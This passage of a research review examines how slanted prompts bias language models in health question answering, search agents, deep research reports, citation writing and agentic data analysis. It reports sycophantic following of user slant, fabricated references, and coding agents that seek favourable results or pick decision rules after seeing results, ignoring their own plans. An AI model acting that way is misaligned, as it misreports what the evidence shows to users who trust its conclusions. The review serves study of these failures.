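Unlike a change in agreement, a change in accuracy is clearly an improvement or a decline. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used health questions with a known medical consensus. They worded each question in three ways, one neutral, one presupposing the right answer and one presupposing the wrong answer. For example, Dupixent does treat eczema, so the misleading version is "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?"

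They asked the questions without any document, with a document that supports the right answer, and with one that supports the wrong answer. These are GPT-4.1's rates of correct answers on 27 general health questions:

| Document in the prompt | Question presupposes the right answer | Neutral question | Question presupposes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
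| One harmful document | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

Without a document, GPT-4.1's accuracy was about 22 points lower with misleading questions than with neutral ones. That figure is imprecise because it reflects a difference of only six answers, 18 right instead of 24. With a helpful document, the drop was only 5 points. The document had a much larger effect than the question, since replacing a helpful document with a harmful one lowered accuracy on neutral questions by about 60 points.

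Amirshahi and colleagues say that the order in the top row, with scores highest for the helpful presupposition and lowest for the misleading one, holds across models and datasets. Their tables contain quite a few exceptions. Without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% on 22 questions about COVID-19 with either presupposition and 86.3% with neither. With a helpful document about COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 95.8% when the question was misleading and 86.0% when it presupposed the right answer.

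The wording may explain some of this, because the two versions of the prompt differ in authority and tone as well as in what they presuppose. When a treatment works, the version that presupposes the right answer cites the user's doctor and asks how the treatment works, while in the misleading version the user doubts a rumour. When a treatment doesn't work, the version citing the doctor is the misleading one.

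### Slanted questions and slanted premises

The slant in a prompt can come from its question ("Is this a consumer issue?") or from an accompanying premise ("The user is unhappy with a shop"). In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using problems in law, medicine and finance, and some simulated robot tasks. In one legal example, someone asks which office of a national chain to name in a small claim. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer.

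They tested nine models with openly available weights, ranging from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time. The table shows averages over the nine models, calculated from the published results:

| What carries the slant | Slant towards the right answer | Slant towards a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
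| Question only | 80% | 44% |
| Premise only | 80% | 74% |
| Both | 82% | 47% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the question causes the damage and that a misleading premise has little effect. But the 74% in the table is reason for suspicion. It is well above the neutral score, so the misleading premise appears to have helped.

The question templates probably explain this. Kim and colleagues call the premise-only question neutral in the multiple-choice format, but the template they print is "Is this A based on…", where A is the right answer. If the models received that wording, the question named the right answer while the premise suggested a different one. The comparison would then show that models follow the option named in the question, but it would not show that slanted premises are harmless.

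In the other rows, naming a wrong option lowers accuracy a lot, and adding a matching premise doesn't lower it further.

Model size also made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84% when the question named the right option and 34% when it named a wrong one, a gap of 50 points. The 70B version scored 67% and 61%. Both helpful and misleading slants affected the larger model less. All nine models are far weaker than current frontier models, so the averages in the table probably overstate the problem for people using frontier models.

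These effects are still much larger than the 4 points that Yun and colleagues found, even though both experiments kept the facts fixed. The experiments measure different things, and the answer format may matter too. The models in *Framing QA* had to answer multiple-choice questions in at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason. The models answering medical questions had to give a rationale and cite trials. Having to go through the evidence may have made them less sensitive to framing, but neither experiment tested this.

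### When there is no best-supported answer

*Framing QA* and the health questions have correct answers, so a slanted prompt can make a model wrong. Yun and colleagues measured only consistency, although their clinical questions also have a best-supported answer, the conclusion of the Cochrane review. For peer review, the average human rating is a rough substitute for a correct answer, but nothing similar exists for footnote 6.

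Good evidence seems to limit the effect of a slanted prompt. A single helpful document removed most of the effect of a misleading question on GPT-4.1. In the footnote 6 case, GPT-5 had all the relevant articles, but they don't settle what Chubin and Moitra meant. A slant might therefore influence an interpretation more than a medical conclusion, because a model can adopt the slanted interpretation without contradicting the texts. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested the same kind of slant on both kinds of task.

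Sorting answers into a fixed set of labels also hides some of what a slant changes. Suppose two answers say a treatment works, but one uses its 150 words to describe the benefits and the other the side effects. Gemini would give them the same label, and Yun and colleagues would count them as agreeing. In scholarly interpretation, that difference in emphasis may be most of what a reader takes away.

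## Which sources a model finds and cites under a slanted request

Yun and colleagues handed every model the same few abstracts, so it isn't surprising that opposite questions barely changed which ones it cited. A model that searches for its own sources has many more to choose from. Suppose a scholar asks one to explain why scientists cite each other, and adds that citations are often tools of persuasion. This nudge could tilt the answer at four steps:

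1. Search terms: the model may search for "citation as persuasion" where it would otherwise have searched for "theories of citation".
2. Documents opened: it may open Gilbert's article on persuasion and skip Kaplan's on intellectual debts.
3. Sources cited: it may read both and cite only Gilbert.
4. The role of each citation: it may cite both, but present Kaplan's view as the naive one that Gilbert corrected.

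The model can reasonably favor Gilbert somewhat, since a scholar who mentions persuasion presumably wants to hear about that work. But the question was general, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer that the model never looked for Kaplan.

### What a hint does to a search

People were slanting their searches before language models existed. They tend to put their own hypothesis into a query, and the search engine returns pages that match it. According to the research reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), they don't notice or correct for the bias in their queries. But the results don't always lean the same way as the query. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that left-leaning and right-leaning queries both brought up more ideological results, but right-leaning queries shifted the results towards left-leaning sources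 on every search engine tested.

Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the closest test with language models in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents and asked questions such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Each world had documents supporting the right answer and a balancing set supporting a wrong one. In one condition, the user nudged the model by saying that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked it to check. The model could take eight actions, using each to search by keyword or open a document.

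The table shows how many percentage points the hint took off each of three measures, over about 200 worlds per model. "Right evidence" means at least one document that supports the correct answer.

| Model | Found the right evidence | Opened it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.5 | −42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 |
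| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 0 to +2 | +0.5 to +1.5 | +1 to +2 |

The same hint affected different models at different steps. GPT-5.6 Luna opened the right evidence in 151 of 200 runs without the hint and in only 41 with it, mostly because its searches stopped returning that evidence. Qwen3-Next usually still found the evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 135 runs but still appeared to follow the hint in 45% of those. The hint had essentially no effect on the last three Claude models.

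*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in choosing which evidence to test from bias in interpreting evidence, and notes that most earlier work on language models examined bias in interpretation. Luna's problem was in choosing what to test, while MiniMax's was largely in interpretation. A reader could not have distinguished the two problems from the final answers alone.

Copying a word from the prompt can do more harm in a search than in an essay. An essay in which GPT-5 borrows "genealogy" from a nudge has a borrowed word in it. But if Luna puts the user's wrong name into a keyword search that returns at most three documents, it gets documents containing that name. Luna did repeat the name in its queries, though Xiao and Yu point out that they can't tell whether it was copying the prompt or favoring confirming evidence. Searching for the name is also a sensible way to start when a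 user asks for a check, but it is a mistake to stop there.

When the models were also told to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next opened the right evidence 22.5 points more often and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened hardly any more of that evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened the right evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A scholar who sees a model consult both sides therefore can't assume that it weighed them well.

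A slanted query could matter even if it only changed the order of the results. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu kept the same three documents on the first page but swapped the positions of the one supporting the wrong answer and the one supporting the right answer. The nine models with a clear effect adopted the wrong answer 8 to 66 points more often when the document supporting it came first. When the prompt included all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one of ten models. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that tests with supplied documents, like the one by Yun and colleagues, understate what can go wrong when a model searches.

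These experiments used invented facts, documents of under twenty words and a crude search tool, so the percentages don't apply to scholarly research. The hint was also a claim about the answer, unlike a remark that citations are tools of persuasion, which a model may treat more as a description of the topic.

### Searches that build on what they find

In a longer search, an early tilt can grow. A model that reads a supporting document first may write its next query in that document's terms, open more documents like it, and stop before it reaches any opposition. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, studied this process in deep research agents, which are systems that search in several rounds and then write a report with citations. (This is a different Xiao.)

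Each document gets a score from −1 to +1 for how far it opposes or supports a claim. In an invented pool of ten documents, six score +1 and four score −1, for an average of +0.2. An agent that sees supporting documents first might read three supporting and one opposing, for an average of +0.5. If it sees opposing documents first, it might read one supporting and three opposing, for an average of −0.5. The pool's average measures what the documents support overall, and the 1.0-point difference between the agent's two averages measures how much the order changed what it read.

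Xiao and colleagues prove that no single estimate can answer both questions. An estimate that recovers the pool's average under any order will give about +0.2 in both cases, so the difference between the two estimates is about zero, even though the order strongly affected what the agent read.

For the first question they developed a correction:

corrected average = average predicted score + (1/*K*) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (*N* × *p* × *s*)

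The predicted scores come from a model that estimates every document's score before the search begins. The sum runs over the documents the agent read. *N* is the number of documents in the pool, *K* is the maximum number of rounds, *p* is the probability that the agent picks that document at that point, and *s* is the probability that the search lasts that long. In a pool of ten, a document with a 40% chance of being picked has a weight of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.4), or a quarter, because the agent was four times as likely to pick it as it would have been at random. The estimate is unstable when the agent reads only a few documents, so the researchers usually move it partway back towards the predicted average.

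In one experiment, researchers ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims with a fixed set of documents, three times with supporting documents ranked first and three times with opposing ones first. Each pair of runs, one per ranking, began with the same state, first query and random numbers, so only the ranking could make them diverge. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had opened different sequences of documents.

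After two documents, the average scores of what the paired runs had read differed by 0.58. This figure ignores the direction of the difference, so a reshuffle with no slant would also produce a gap. Two independent draws of two documents each, from a large and evenly divided pool, would differ by 0.75 on average. The experiment shows that agents are sensitive to what they see early on, but it is weaker evidence that they drift towards the side they see first.

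The correction reduced the gap to 0.07 and the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 without any search. On 200 medical review questions, averaging the documents read already gave an error of 0.17, and the correction reduced it by only 9%. The correction also requires a known pool and a record of every probability, which nobody has for a commercial agent searching the open web.

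In another experiment with 4,800 runs, Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds, or both. The effect of letting the agent choose documents was fairly consistent across repeated runs (0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency), but the effect of letting it decide when to stop was not (0.10). As their proof implies, differences between corrected estimates predicted the effect of document choice poorly, with rank correlations of about 0.25.

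These conditions varied the ranking, the choice of documents and the stopping rule, but not the slant of the user's request. The paired design would work well for testing slant, because a researcher could keep the pool, the ranking and the random numbers the same, change only the user's wording, and compare what the agent reads.

### One-sided questions and one-sided reports

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave slanted requests to real products. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and worded them to favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model then sorted the statements in each answer by whether they agreed with the question's slant, disagreed with it or were neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement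 on each side.

In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers among deep research agents was 54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for both YouChat and Perplexity, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode. GPT-5 was more one-sided with ordinary web search, at 69.7%.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy and illustrate it with two questions to GPT-5 Deep Research, "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?" Each question produced a mostly one-sided report. The second report included the claims that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, and that plastic waste rose at one university after a ban because students bought other drinks.

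The pair suggests that the system followed the slant of the prompt, since a system with a fixed opinion on bottled water would not have switched sides. But "why should we ban" is a request for reasons in favour of a ban, so it is closer to an explicit instruction than to a nudge, and a report that gives only those reasons does answer the question.

For the other questions, the percentages can't show that the wording was responsible, because nobody asked a neutral version. If "Should we ban bottled water?" also produced one-sided reports 60% of the time, the slanted wording would have had little effect. A report may be one-sided because the model has a settled view, because most of the sources it found agree, or because the evidence does point one way. The total also counts reports that take the user's side together with reports that take the opposite side.

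The definition of "one-sided" is also a problem, because a report with a hundred statements for a ban and one against it counts as balanced, while a report with only neutral statements counts as one-sided. Longer reports have more chances to include the one opposing statement needed to count as balanced. Based on the published averages, GPT-5's deep research reports contained about 124 relevant statements each and Copilot's about 5, which may explain part of the gap between their rates of one-sided reports, 54.7% and 94.8%.

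*DeepTRACE* measures the slant of a report's statements but doesn't compare the sources behind opposite reports. It shows that a reference list doesn't reliably show which sources an agent used. YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two thirds of them uncited. GPT-5's deep research had the most accurate citations, but about a fifth of them didn't support the statements they were attached to, according to a model judge whose verdicts matched human checkers' only moderately. If a slanted request changed which scholars such a system cites, one would still have to check whether the system had used their work.

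### Citing from memory

Without a search tool, a model has to recall its sources and may invent them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten mid-sized and smaller models for references on about a hundred topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then looked the references up in three scholarly databases. When he asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references counted as fabricated, compared with 55.0% when he asked for foundational work. All ten models did worse on recent work.

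This effect comes from the request's wording but not from an interpretive slant, since neither prompt favours a school of thought or a conclusion. The prompt for recent work also restricts the dates to 2020–2025, so the two prompts cover different papers. Newer papers appear less often in a model's training data, and some may be missing from it.

Both percentages also overstate how often references were invented outright. Naser counted a reference as fabricated unless its title, authors and year closely matched a database record. Across the whole audit, which also included prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from, 42% of references failed this test. More than half of the failures were near misses, and when he had a model with web search check 75 of them, it found 71 to be real. Counting near misses as real lowers the overall rate to about 17%. He doesn't report how recent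 and foundational work compare under this looser standard, so the gap between them may be smaller than 19 points.

Language models cite selectively even when the request has no slant. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the titles, authors and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked for suitable references. Of the suggestions that matched a real publication, over 60% were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. A nudge towards a famous scholar may therefore change little, because the model would have cited that scholar anyway. A nudge towards an obscure one has to counteract this tendency, and if the model has learned little about the work, it may produce a garbled reference.

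### Supporting and critical citations

A model can also cite the right paper but give it the wrong role. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed almost 64,000 sentences with citations, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025. They gave six models the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title and the section heading, and asked each model to write a replacement that cited the same number of works. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or just mentioning it.

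People's sentences were contrasting 19% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the models' sentences. When the original sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35–51% of cases, and it was supporting in 12–31%. In one example, the original sentence cited research showing that language models fail at a practical form of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a different paper as evidence that such abilities can emerge.

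Guesswork could explain part of this, since the surrounding sentences may not reveal that a criticism is coming, and a model that has to guess will tend to choose the more common kinds of citation. But guessing should mainly have produced more mentions, which make up 60% of the human sentences, and five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than people did. GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations stayed at 10–11% even when it was given the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract.

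The labels are imperfect, but human readers saw the same shift. Three annotators classified 77 sentences, and by majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, while supporting citations rose from 37% to 55%.

Live web search didn't reduce GPT-5.1's tilt away from contrasting sentences. In a subset where a third of the human-written sentences were contrasting, 10.9% of the model's sentences were contrasting when it wrote from memory and 10.2% when it wrote with search. The tilt seems to arise when the model writes the sentence, after any search.

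This gives some support to Simons's suggestion that GPT-5 is reluctant to set scholars against each other, which might explain why it never read footnote 6 as a rebuke. But Liu and colleagues had models write citations, not interpret them. The "contrasting" category is also broad enough to include naming a rival method. And every model received the same prompt, so the experiment measures default behaviour and can't show how much a prompt favouring criticism would change it.

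### Whether an interpretive nudge changes who gets cited

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a slanted request changes which sources a model finds and cites. Simons supplied the three texts to be interpreted, so his nudges could not lead GPT-5 to other scholars. The experiment with fictional worlds shows that a user's hint can change which documents a model finds, but that hint named a possible answer, and the documents were not tied to any scholars or schools of thought.

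Data from Liu and colleagues give one indirect reason to expect a slanted prompt to affect which sources a model cites. The papers that people cited in contrasting sentences were newer than those they cited in supporting sentences and had fewer citations, averaging 322 against 583. The models also cited less famous papers in contrasting sentences than in supporting ones, though their contrasting citations went to work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people chose. A prompt that makes a model more critical might therefore change which papers it cites as well as what it says about them. The link between a citation's role and its source is only a correlation, and nobody has checked whether changing the role changes the source.

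The persuasion example would be simple to test. One group of prompts could describe citations as tools of persuasion, another could describe them as acknowledgments of intellectual debt, and a third could include an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. Each prompt would ask for ten sources on why scientists cite, and the researcher would count how often Gilbert and Kaplan appear in each group's results.

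The baseline needs care because lists of references vary a lot between runs. When Naser gave a model the same prompt three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared only once matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Much of the difference between two lists may therefore be references to papers that don't exist, and counting them would make any slanted prompt seem to have a large effect.

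A second version of the test could give the model a fixed list of candidate papers and change only the request. This would show whether the slant affects which papers the model chooses from the list. If the model left Kaplan out when it had to search but not when he was on the list, the slant would have acted through the search. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar design for testing prestige, which keeps each paper's title and abstract the same and changes only the signs of its authority.

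## Slanted instructions in data analysis: methods, estimates and verdicts

Simons's theme codes show that a nudge shifted some of GPT-5's interpretations, but not whether it changed what the model noticed in the texts or only what the model made of it. Data analysis is easier to take apart. An AI agent writes code, the code produces numbers, and the agent then writes a conclusion about them, so a researcher can check each stage separately:

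- Methods: the choices that turn raw data into a test, such as whom to include, how to measure the outcome and which statistical model to fit.
- Estimates: the resulting numbers, such as the size of an effect and its margin of error.
- Verdict: the written answer to the research question, such as "the data support the hypothesis".

Methods, estimates and verdicts don't always change together, even when people do the analysis. In one project, 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues note in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) that the share of a team's tests that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

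### How much agents disagree anyway

AI agents also disagree when nobody slants the prompt. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same ten years of trading data for a stock market fund and the same six questions, including how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be true because the share price rose over the period. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation in the agents' volume estimates.

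The choice of model also affected the method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. A scholar who changes the model and the prompt together therefore can't tell which changed the result.

Instructions that favour no conclusion can still narrow the range of methods agents use. Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents for an average change per year, and all of them fitted a trend line. None used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen in an earlier study with similar questions. Gao and Xiao suspect that the wording of their instructions is partly responsible.

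### Hints and explicit instructions

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested slanted prompts on three datasets. The hypotheses concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, how AI assistance affects the time programmers need for a task, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Agents running on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, analysed the data on their own. The researchers chose in advance which quantity the agents would estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they measured different things.

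They used five versions of the prompt, which they call personas. One was neutral. The sceptical version describes the agent as suspecting that the hypothesis is false, and the favourable version describes it as already convinced that the hypothesis is true. Both count as nudges, though they are much blunter than Simons's paragraphs. The last two versions explicitly tell the agent to search for the analysis that best supports the hypothesis, one more forcefully than the other.

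The five personas produced 4,946 runs. An AI auditor, itself a Claude model, read the full record of each run and looked for serious faults such as invented results or the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

Agents found support for the hypothesis in a larger share of runs with the most forceful confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question, and it appeared in all four models. The difference between the sceptical and favourable personas was modest by comparison.

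The auditor rejected far more runs under the explicit instructions. The table shows the percentage it excluded:

| Persona | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Neutral | 23 | 5 | 29 |
| Favourable | 22 | 3 | 31 |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53 | 41 | 82 |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57 | 48 | 84 |

Removing these runs narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it. Such an audit catches the most blatant cases, but many of the runs that pass are still slanted in the prompt's direction. The auditor was also the same model as one of the four analysts, so it may miss some of the errors that model makes.

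The explicit instructions differ from the hints in content as well as directness. Bertran and colleagues added a short passage to the neutral prompt for each of the two hints, but they replaced the whole prompt for the confirmation-seeking personas with a longer one that also recommends particular kinds of analysis. Some of the 34 to 66 points may come from this technical guidance, and a single sentence asking for support might have a smaller effect.

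*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But the agents did search for favourable results when the request presented the search as a legitimate part of the analysis. How much they exaggerated depended on how much freedom the research design left them.

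### A verdict that moved without the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question from the 73-team project to two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, follow the plan, and then state whether the data supported the hypothesis. Each agent did this 20 times under each of three prompts.

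The first was the standard prompt. The second added a nudge, a statement that the agent believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. The third added an explicit instruction to look for defensible results that fit the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported it:

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
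| Standard | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Explicit instruction | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The standard prompt isn't quite neutral. It mentions that an earlier study found no general effect and asks whether that finding holds up, which may have made verdicts of support less common. But most of the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance, so "lack of support" was a reasonable reading of them.

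With the stated belief, the average estimated effect barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief changed the agents' methods but not their estimates or verdicts.

The evidence for the change in methods is weaker than this suggests. Alizadeh and colleagues compared 193 choices, such as whether to include Italy, which Claude Code did 37 percentage points more often, and whether to use data from 1990, which Codex did 25 points more often. None of the differences is statistically detectable on its own. For a choice that agents make half the time, two batches of 20 runs will typically differ by about 16 points by chance, so a few gaps above 30 are to be expected. The changes in the two agents were also unrelated to each other. Each agent may respond to a belief in its own way, but pure noise would also produce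 unrelated changes.

The verdicts also don't rule out an effect of the belief. Across the two agents combined, support rose from 5 of 40 runs to 9 of 40. The 95% interval for that 10-point increase is about −7 to +27 points, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

The explicit instruction raised Claude Code's rate of support for the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, which can't be chance. Yet the average share of a run's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the margins of error overlap. Claude Code also changed its methods, for example by cutting ordinary linear regression from 60% of its models to 22%, but the new mix of models gave much the same range of results.

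Codex's share of significantly negative estimates barely changed, from 23.4% to 24.7%. Its share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, and Alizadeh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer its methods. This seems backwards, because positive estimates contradict the hypothesis and an agent trying to support it should produce fewer of them. The margins of error overlap here too, but if anything the result suggests that the instruction influenced Codex's estimates somewhat.

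In a sense Claude Code only did what the user asked. But someone who reads the conclusion without the prompt will be told that the data support the hypothesis, even though the results look much like those of the runs that concluded the opposite.

### How one set of numbers can yield two verdicts

An analyst needs a *decision rule* to turn many estimates into one verdict. The rule specifies what pattern of results counts as support for the hypothesis. Suppose a run estimates the effect of immigration on support for six policies. Five estimates are negative, two of them statistically significant, and the sixth is positive but not significant.

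| Decision rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least four of the six effects are negative and significant | Not supported |
| Most of the effects are negative | Supported |
| At least one effect is negative and significant | Supported |

An agent that chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore choose the verdict without altering a single number.

Claude Code did roughly this in some of its runs. In one, 16 of the 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction, and the agent decided afterwards that this amounted to support. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimates all come from the same surveys and one pattern in the data can be counted many times. In another run, the agent specified a combined index of the six policies for its main analysis. The index showed no significant effect, and the agent used a looser count instead.

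Only three runs loosened a rule in this way. Alizadeh and colleagues think most of the change came from plans with no rule. With the explicit instruction, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. With the standard prompt, 9 plans had no rule, and 2 of those runs ended in support.

Missing rules can't explain most of the change, however, because only three more plans lacked one. The totals also imply that support rose from none of 11 to at least 6 of 8 among the runs whose plans contained a rule. The conclusions changed more than the plans did, and the number that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Claude Code seems to have disregarded its rules more than it omitted them. If so, a rule in the plan offers little protection unless someone checks that the conclusion follows it.

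Balani and Panda isolated the verdict by giving a model finished results to interpret, so it had no methods or estimates to change. They wrote four summaries of an invented study, each with a different result: a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, convincing evidence of no effect, and a sample too small to tell. They paired each summary with each of four requests: a neutral one, one for honesty, one for harsh criticism and one for any sign of significance. They collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all, and a judge model compared each response with the correct interpretation.

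The request for harsh criticism changed the model's verdicts most clearly. When the effect in the data was real, the model misjudged it in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none of 30 after the neutral request. It questioned the numbers rather than denying them, citing the small sample or results that looked too uniform, and concluded that the effect might not be trustworthy.

The request for significance did not have the opposite effect. The judge found that only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result more favourably than the facts allowed. After this request, all 30 responses about the small study got the conclusion wrong, but most of them were too confident that there was no effect, whereas the user wanted a significant one. The 100% error rate for this combination is therefore a poor measure of steering.

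Tone changed much more often than the claims did. When the study convincingly showed no effect, the request for significance never changed the conclusion, but in 90% of responses it made the language more positive or more negative than in a neutral summary, which can mislead readers even when the conclusion is correct.

The tone labels are not entirely reliable. "Tone only" should mean that the main claim is still correct, but the judge applied it to all 30 harsh responses about the real effect and also marked 29 of them as wrong. The experiment also used only four summaries, so another study with an equally real effect might have withstood the criticism better.

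### When a stated belief changes the estimate

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a stronger effect from hints than the weak ones seen so far, partly using the same immigration surveys. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs about a question and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. Each agent fitted models in batches of ten, looking at the results after each batch, until it had 100. It then chose one as its main finding. They ran 20 agents for each belief.

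On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs reported opposite effects on average. The gap between their estimates was 0.020, about 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real connection with people's attitudes. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their beliefs.

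The agents logged every model, so we can see how the gap developed. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which result to report. In one case, two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Both responses are defensible, and controlling for such differences is often a good idea, but applying that scrutiny only to unwelcome results biases the analysis.

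Reviewers would have trouble spotting this in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses across four research questions, and Miao and colleagues based their results on those 137. A majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 analyses they checked.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the other results that an analyst could have obtained. Their *m-value* is

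m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher)

For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed review. If 60 of these gave a result at or below the reported one, then m = 2 × 60 ÷ 4,392, or about 0.03. The reported result would be among the most extreme 3%, though the analysis behind it could still be sound. This interpretation assumes that the collection is a fair sample of reasonable analyses, but the analyses came from agents with their own habits and assigned beliefs.

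### Where the slant enters

Bertran et al. and Alizadeh et al. agree that explicit instructions can have a much larger effect than hints, but they seem to disagree about what the instructions change. In Bertran et al.'s experiment, confirmation-seeking personas produced clearly lower p-values on the referee and programming questions, so the slant had already affected the estimates. Alizadeh et al. found the change almost entirely in the verdict.

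Part of this disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Bertran and colleagues recorded one main result per run, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of a run's estimates, about 53 for Claude Code with the standard prompt. Suppose an agent fits the same 50 models under two prompts but emphasises a different model under each. The average stays the same, and only the verdict changes. If the agent had to submit a single main result, that choice would change the estimate.

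The tasks also gave agents freedom at different stages. Bertran and colleagues' agents could try many analyses before settling on one, but a single main test largely determined the verdict. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to plan first, which limited their searching, but they then had to summarise dozens of estimates and could choose among them. An agent under pressure to find support may use whatever freedom the task allows.

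Bertran and colleagues' television question fits this account less well. The p-values there differed little between personas, but the rate of support differed by 34 points. So even with one main test per run, some of the slant may have entered when the agent wrote its conclusion.

The same difference in counting may explain why a stated belief affected the results of Miao and colleagues' agents but had no visible effect on Alizadeh and colleagues' estimates. Miao and colleagues looked at the one result that each agent chose to report after seeing 100. They also compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. If opposite beliefs have equally large effects, the first comparison will show twice the effect of the second. But selection can't be the whole explanation, since Miao and colleagues' gap had already begun to grow in the earlier rounds.

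Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between opposing beliefs, which is harder to explain. They fixed the quantity to estimate, but Miao and colleagues report similar gaps when they also fixed it. Perhaps ten compulsory rounds gave a weak preference more opportunities to accumulate. This is a guess, because nobody has varied the number of rounds while keeping the belief the same.

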